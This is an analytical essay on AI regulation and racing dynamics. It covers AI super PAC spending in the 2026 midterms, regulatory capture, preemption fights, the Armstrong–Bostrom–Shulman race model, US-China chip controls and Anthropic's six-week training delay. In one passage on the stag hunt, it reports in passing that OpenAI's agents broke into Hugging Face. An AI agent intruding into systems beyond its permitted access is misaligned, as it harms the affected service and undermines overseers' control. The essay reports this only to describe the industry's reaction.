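The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard reason to expect capture in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a large group of people may fail to act on a shared interest even when they all agree about it, because each member gets the benefit whether or not she helps, and her help makes almost no difference. His encyclopaedia entry, *collective action* (2008), shows how a member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. If the members are identical, one of two firms receives half the benefit of whatever it does for the group, one of ten receives a tenth, and one of a million receives a millionth.

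Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $10 billion in total and spare 330 million Americans $20 billion of harm. The rule is worth having, but each developer would lose $2 billion, so it would pay any one of them to spend $100 million on a campaign that cut the rule's chance of passing by more than five percentage points. The average citizen would gain about $60. A $20 donation in favour of the rule would be worth it to her only if it raised the chance of passing by a third. (These numbers are invented.)

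Large groups can overcome this with what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise people who don't. For example, some unions make membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members insurance. Olson noted that unemployed people have nothing similar, which could make it harder for people who lose their jobs to AI to organise and influence the rules.

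The theory is limited by its assumption that people act out of self-interest, and Olson himself thought it was not very useful for studying philanthropic groups. Voting is also much easier than organising, so politicians may still fear voters who belong to no lobby.

### Spending in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 US congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One of the networks, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its biggest donors. The lighter rules the network favors would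 benefit the whole industry, so these donations fit Olson's prediction that the group members with the most at stake will pay for everyone else.

The rival network, Public First, launched a few months later. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which funds the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go towards elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a network that gets money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

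After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 candidates had won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still uncalled. Together, these come to at least $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker's figure of only $79 million for AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The networks' totals may include overheads and state races, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

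The networks' win rates, 85% for Leading the Future and 59% for Public First, are very weak evidence of influence. Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were running in safe seats. If 40 candidates each have a 95% chance of winning without help, a network that backs them all should expect 38 victories even if its advertisements change no votes. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published five days before the election, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

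Measuring the influence of money on an election requires knowing who would have won without it. Close races give a better idea of this than safe ones. The close race on which Leading the Future spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. It spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, supporting the Republican, who lost.

Money spent on a safe seat may still buy the goodwill of someone who is certain to be in Congress, though not always their agreement. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, later came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Win rates also don't measure the effect of threats. Sledge describes the networks as modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that used a huge fund to punish opponents. If a legislator drops a bill because she fears such a campaign, the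 spending records don't show it.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a former computer engineer in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on AI safety. When he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him and Public First paid for ones supporting him. He finished second in the Democratic primary on 23 June.

Published figures for the race differ, mostly because they come from different dates. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* gave an early count in March, and *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gave a second count six days before the vote.

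| When | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | Transformer |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus a $3.5 million pledge | Brown and colleagues |
| Final | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | Stan |

The final figures add up to about $23 million, while Sledge found $21.3 million in federal records for the two networks. The difference may come from rounding, late filings or money from allies. The $3.5 million pledge, for instance, came from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. By either total, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than three to two.

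The evidence that Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's defeat is weak. In March, Public First's poll had him narrowly ahead with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%, well behind the leader, and each side had reasons to publish its numbers. Prediction markets already had Micah Lasher, the eventual winner, well ahead when the networks had spent only about a tenth of their final total. Traders may have expected the later spending, but quite possibly the $23 million of advertisements did not change the result. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat kept a particular advocate of regulation out of Congress without sending an opponent of it there.

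The campaign may have had more effect on other politicians. Bores warned that it would deter legislators elsewhere from regulating AI, and a single defeat after heavy spending could deter them even if the spending didn't cause it. But the fight also mobilised people who wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

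### Federal override of state laws

The two networks disagree most concretely about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook with light regulation, and it says Congress should take the lead. Public First wants stronger safeguards. It backed the lawmakers who wrote AI laws in New York, California and Colorado, so it presumably doesn't want Congress to replace those laws with weaker ones.

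There is a reasonable case for a single federal rulebook on AI. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complained that some state laws make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He thinks such conflicts hurt small businesses most. His group also estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate deserves less weight, because most of the savings are extra tax revenue that the group's own economist attributed to faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

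Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied that states can try different rules and give Congress examples to build on. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected strongly to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because three years is a very long time in AI.

The industry has mostly failed to get Congress to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit them without a new statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), his executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal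 Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting parts of laws such as Colorado's. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

Federal pressure can weaken or block state AI laws even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two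 to one.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep stricter laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not yet agreed to the change.

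Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes a federal law that sets minimum standards more likely than one that bars states from setting stricter rules. But their 56 Senate seats leave them four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. These hurdles usually help lobbies that oppose regulation, because stopping a law is easier than passing one. A deadlock would spare AI developers a strict federal law, but it would also block the preemption the industry wants, leaving state laws in force.

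### Lobbying, jobs and public comments

Companies also influence AI policy through less visible routes than elections. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, before either network existed. Experts in only four of the 17 interviews considered donations and gifts an important channel, while those in 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials worry about and which solutions they take seriously. For example, companies warned that regulation would help China win an AI race. They also published voluntary safety policies, and some interviewees worried that Anthropic's policy and others like it would become the template for law.

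Thirteen interviews by Wei and colleagues covered direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. They also cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Nine interviews covered control of information. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. As an example of people moving from government to industry, two experts brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company.

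Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that kept out competitors. The group was small and excluded current employees of the main developers, and its opinions cannot show how much any channel of influence changed a law.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about European AI legislation and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted 27 patterns of capture. The most common type was narrative capture, especially claims that regulation stifles innovation. But a company that makes this argument may be right, and making it doesn't prove that any official gave in. By Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, many of these cases would be attempts at influence with unknown results.

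US agencies must usually invite public comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research. This is surprising because companies could in theory swamp agencies with technical material.

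This counts against the idea that companies dominate regulators by giving them overwhelming amounts of evidence, at least in public. Companies could still have influence, because a business with good access to regulators may not need to cite sources. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues counted citations but didn't measure whether agencies acted on them.

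### Who pays for research

Companies fund some of the research done by academics, whom regulators can turn to for independent advice. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, checked funding records for nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% around 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

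These figures are a lower limit because they miss authors who don't acknowledge their funding. They also don't show that money biased anyone's conclusions. Companies may simply fund strong researchers and give them the computing power to do work that others want to cite. Public and nonprofit bodies funded about half of the papers, far more than industry.

An earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite is more worrying for regulators. It found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. Such ties can matter even if no researcher changes her mind because, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, a company can support academics who already agree with it. They may be sincere, but their side of the argument will have more staff and better computers.

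### Officials with AI investments

David Sacks had a clear conflict of interest when he became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, because he remained a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures.

US ethics rules allow the government to waive such conflicts, and Sacks received two waivers. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* reported the first, from March 2025, which let him work on general policy for digital assets. A second followed in June for his AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. He sold some investments, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers"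 that lacked rigorous and objective analysis.

A waiver makes Sacks's arrangement legal but does not remove his financial interest. In his defence, officials in temporary posts like his often get waivers, and a government that refused everyone with investments would lose many people who understand the industry. He may also have favoured light regulation because he believes in it. He presided over looser limits on chip exports to China, but that does not show whether his holdings affected his advice.

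David Sacks's case also shows that a time limit may achieve little. Temporary officials can work only 130 days in a year, and in September 2025 senators sent a letter asking whether he had exceeded that limit (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reported that he left the post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science and technology council, and that he said he would keep helping with Trump's AI policy. Six months later, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

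Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his handling of a company suspected of smuggling chips. His department says it followed proper procedure. A government that owns shares in a company it regulates has a similar conflict of interest, though the profits go to the public.

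### Does regulation need the industry's help?

Companies can reply, largely correctly, that regulators would write bad rules without them. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. One interviewee described a congressional hearing in which former officials working for a cryptocurrency exchange gave useful advice on preventing crime, mixed with points that suited their employer.

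But this only justifies asking companies for what they know. Regulators can require test results, question engineers and pay independent experts to check the answers. They can do all of this without letting a company's president fund candidates or letting an investor keep his shares while he makes policy. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that officials can get much of the published research from universities. Information that only developers have is harder to replace, and a voluntary system lets them choose which parts to share. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and independent funding for research, which would at least help officials notice what is missing.

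### Do safety-minded companies want rules that suit them?

In the oldest theory of regulatory capture, established companies ask for strict regulation because it keeps out new competitors. Critics can make the same charge against Anthropic, which markets itself as a careful developer and funds a network that favours stronger safeguards. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that, even without a ban on newcomers, a large company may want the law to require what it already does, to raise its rivals' costs but not its own.

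That is a real motive, but there is weaker evidence that AI rules are mainly meant to block start-ups. Only three interviews mentioned using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would exempt most small companies, and Fiefia's bill placed its heaviest duties on developers that earned at least $500 million a year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules rather than asked for new ones. It also warns that other groups, such as lawyers and healthcare providers, may try to use AI regulation to protect their own business.

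Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve private interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes companies that complain of capture to avoid regulation altogether. An investor who says safety rules would only help Anthropic may be right, but may also own shares in a competitor.

A fairer test is what a proposed rule would do. If it would make Anthropic publish things it would rather keep private, or let an outsider stop one of its launches, then the company is asking for a burden on itself. The critics have a much better case if the rule would turn Anthropic's current practices into law and leave the company to judge its own compliance. The same test applies to Leading the Future's national rulebook, which could spare companies pointless paperwork or simply remove the state laws they dislike.

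## Why developers and states race

Companies that lobby against safety rules often warn that the rules would help China win the AI race. The warning serves their interests, but people who want slower development describe the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written by employees of frontier developers who petitioned the US government about the pace of AI, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If this is right, a developer that cares about safety may still cut corners because it expects its rivals to do so.

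### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer of them.

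Only the winner's precautions then matter. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds another team winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

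They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. The follower gains from undercutting the leader only if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is therefore D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

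With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader went above 0.6, the follower would undercut it on safety. At 0.8, for example, the follower would get 0.4 by losing and almost 0.5 by undercutting. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

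Hostility makes the winner less careful because a team that hates losing will accept a bigger risk of disaster to avoid it. The leader has to drop precautions until such a rival no longer finds it worthwhile to drop more. Armstrong and colleagues assume all teams have the same enmity, but only the follower's affects how far the leader must cut safety. A leader that wishes its rival well would therefore still have to cut safety if the rival hated losing.

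In the general case, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. When µ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. For µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
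|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

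Armstrong and colleagues reach the surprising conclusion that a race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling. This result doesn't necessarily count against letting outsiders check whether a developer keeps its safety promises, since that is a different kind of knowledge, but in practice inspections may reveal capability too. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A rival could take that as a reason to hurry. However, Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes teams less likely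 to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

### How well the model fits

Taken literally, the model predicts that two evenly matched developers who know each other's capabilities will take no precautions, because D/e is then zero. The model must be leaving something out, because OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals and both clearly take some precautions. OpenAI even shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

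Safety may not always slow development. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Altman described shelving the model as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. In that case, caution also served the company's commercial interest.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It may well work for practices that recruits can see and that cost little. But Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the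 whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race on capabilities as well as on responsible practices, and he thinks its safety standards are too low to make that worthwhile.

Other precautions do slow developers down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Developers have reason to take precautions that barely slow them down, whether or not they are racing. The race model is about the precautions that slow them down more, which may be the ones that prevent a catastrophe.

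The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, which hasn't happened. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Several companies sell frontier models, and the second-best one still brings in billions of dollars. When a developer loses so little by coming second, enmity is low and the leader can be careful.

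This could change if AI takes over the work of improving AI. A three-month lead might then grow instead of shrinking, and being first would be worth much more. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help to build their successors. Nobody knows whether a lead would grow large enough to shut out everyone else. But developers and governments act on what they expect, so a widespread belief that the winner will take all could produce a reckless race even if it is false.

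### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position in the most common way, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a different problem, now called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare and will stay if sure that the others will.

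The payoffs below, which are invented, show the difference for a developer with one rival.

| Outcome | Its payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Its payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in whether the developer prefers racing alone to both sides holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma it does, so it should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Reassurance is therefore useless, and only a penalty for racing would help. In the stag hunt the developer prefers that both hold back, so it should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

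Developers' beliefs about how dangerous racing is determine which of these games they are in. If two equally capable developers with the values from the race model both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 1 − e/2. If one drops enough precautions to be sure of winning, and this creates a chance d of disaster, it gets 1 − d. Racing alone is worthwhile only if d is less than e/2. If enmity (e) is 0.5, a developer that puts the risk at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 50% is in a stag hunt. In both games, a developer does better by racing if its rival races.

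People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about what would stop the race. But even a frightened developer is tempted to cut precautions slightly, because a tiny cut adds almost no danger and may be enough to win. Its rival may respond with a slightly bigger cut. Armstrong and colleagues describe these successive cuts as a ratchet that can end in very high danger.

Many developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In the blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they supported Amodei's September proposal to slow down, and that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

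This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down and would sign the same statements. The Tech Trenches post calls Anthropic's first pledge to slow down a pledge "that never has to be kept", because it applied only if every rival did the same. That is a little unfair, since a sincere player in a stag hunt should make its pledge conditional, but an insincere player could make the same pledge without giving anything up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. In either game, developers would find it easier to cooperate if they could check on each other.

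### The United States and China

The two governments have shown less interest in slowing down. In July 2025 the White House called its national AI plan *Winning the Race*. When Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Later that month Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year.

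In the race model, a lead gives the leader time to take precautions, so a leader who is a year ahead should be more careful than one who is a month ahead. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, that the country should keep its lead instead of giving up any of it for precautions. This makes sense if he thinks the danger is small, or if he wants the lead for military and economic reasons that the model leaves out.

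Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported Xi saying at the White House that people must make sure AI is "always under human control". But according to Alberto, Xi also dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China would have been cooperating with a country that was trying to keep it behind.

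The White House and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both announced that the summit had produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't limit what either country builds, and Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

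The United States tries to stay ahead mainly by controlling chip exports, and its policy has changed direction more than once. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule then limited shipments to half the quantity sold to American customers, required independent testing in the United States and imposed a 25% tariff. By 11 May, officials had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for firms with Chinese links, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a House committee report cited in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*.

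China then turned many of the chips away because it wants its companies to use Chinese processors. In November, around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. If Beijing expected the next year to decide the race, it would probably have taken them. It seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers, which suggests that it is preparing for a long competition. Individual Chinese companies may feel more urgency. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research suggesting that leading Chinese developers trained models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China.

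In November 2026 the US tightened the controls again. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that a rule of 16 November requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s or H200s provide. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

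Controls like these could make the race safer or more dangerous. They widen the leader's lead, which allows more precautions, but they may also make the follower more hostile, which allows fewer. Suppose they raise D from 0.3 to 0.4 and the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. If enmity rose only to 0.6, the chance of disaster would fall to 33%. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the model can't be used to determine whether the controls are wise, but it implies that their effect on enmity matters as well as the months they add to the American lead. A wider lead also helps only if the leader uses it to take more precautions.

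ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down more than most people think without falling behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up much of the difference by learning from American models, for instance through distillation, in which they train their own models on the outputs of American ones. If American developers held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might not change much.

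The argument is strongest for delayed releases, which do not slow research inside American companies. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to use up a good part of the lead, though probably not all of it. The estimates could also go out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If the defences keep working, holding back American models would slow China less, but the American lead should also grow.

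### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because competitors are so close.

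A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so when training starts the company will have better methods than it had in November and will make up much of the lost time. Other developers are also free to carry on.

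Rules about how developers use their models could achieve more. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

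The estimate of two to three days is good evidence that delaying one training run at one company would hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses a proposal, based on similar reasoning, that laboratories in several countries pause together, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

The delay may still be useful. In the race model, the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner is, not on when the first powerful AI arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model safer and still stays in front, the chance of disaster falls even if the date hardly moves. If it loses the lead, the extra care protects people from Anthropic's model but not from the winner's. A leader can therefore do some good alone, but only if the delay is shorter than its lead, and Anthropic's lead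 over its American rivals is at most a few months.

The delay might also reassure rivals if they could verify it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The delay is probably real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume, and rivals cannot check. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates, although Mowshowitz says developers have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised.

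Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, but it gives other companies no reason to think that investors will punish a pause of a few weeks.

Lifland thinks much longer delays are necessary. He expects it to take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and the United States' lead over China is far shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states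 must not build it first.

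## Why rivals fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all

Lifland's plan would need the United States and China to make a deal and keep it. If racing is as dangerous as he thinks, the right deal would leave both countries better off. But countries often fail to agree even when they know a fight will badly hurt them both.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on a settlement that would leave both sides better off than war. If two countries could foresee how a war would end, they could divide the disputed territory that way at the start and avoid the destruction. Even if they can only guess at the outcome, some division should be better for both than fighting.

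An AI race raises the same puzzle. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and the race has a 20% chance of destroying it. If they are equally likely to win, racing is worth 40 to each of them, which is half of the 80 that survives on average. An even split would give each of them 50. Any other split that gives both sides more than 40 also beats racing, so they have plenty of room to bargain. (These numbers are invented.)

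Fearon gave three reasons why rivals might still race. A side may have private information about its strength, it may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, or the stakes may be indivisible. He found indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation of real wars.

### Hidden capabilities

Suppose A has secretly built a better model and would win a race 70% of the time. Racing is then worth 56 to A, so it refuses an even split. A can tell B about the model, but a weaker A would make the same claim to get a bigger share, so B has reason to doubt it.

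B therefore has to guess whether A is strong or weak. If B offers 56, A accepts either way, and B keeps 44. If B offers 40, a weak A accepts and B keeps 60, but a strong A races and B can expect only 24. The low offer is better for B if B thinks the chance that A is strong is below 44%. B may therefore knowingly risk a race. If A turns out to be strong, they race even though both would have preferred a 58–42 split.

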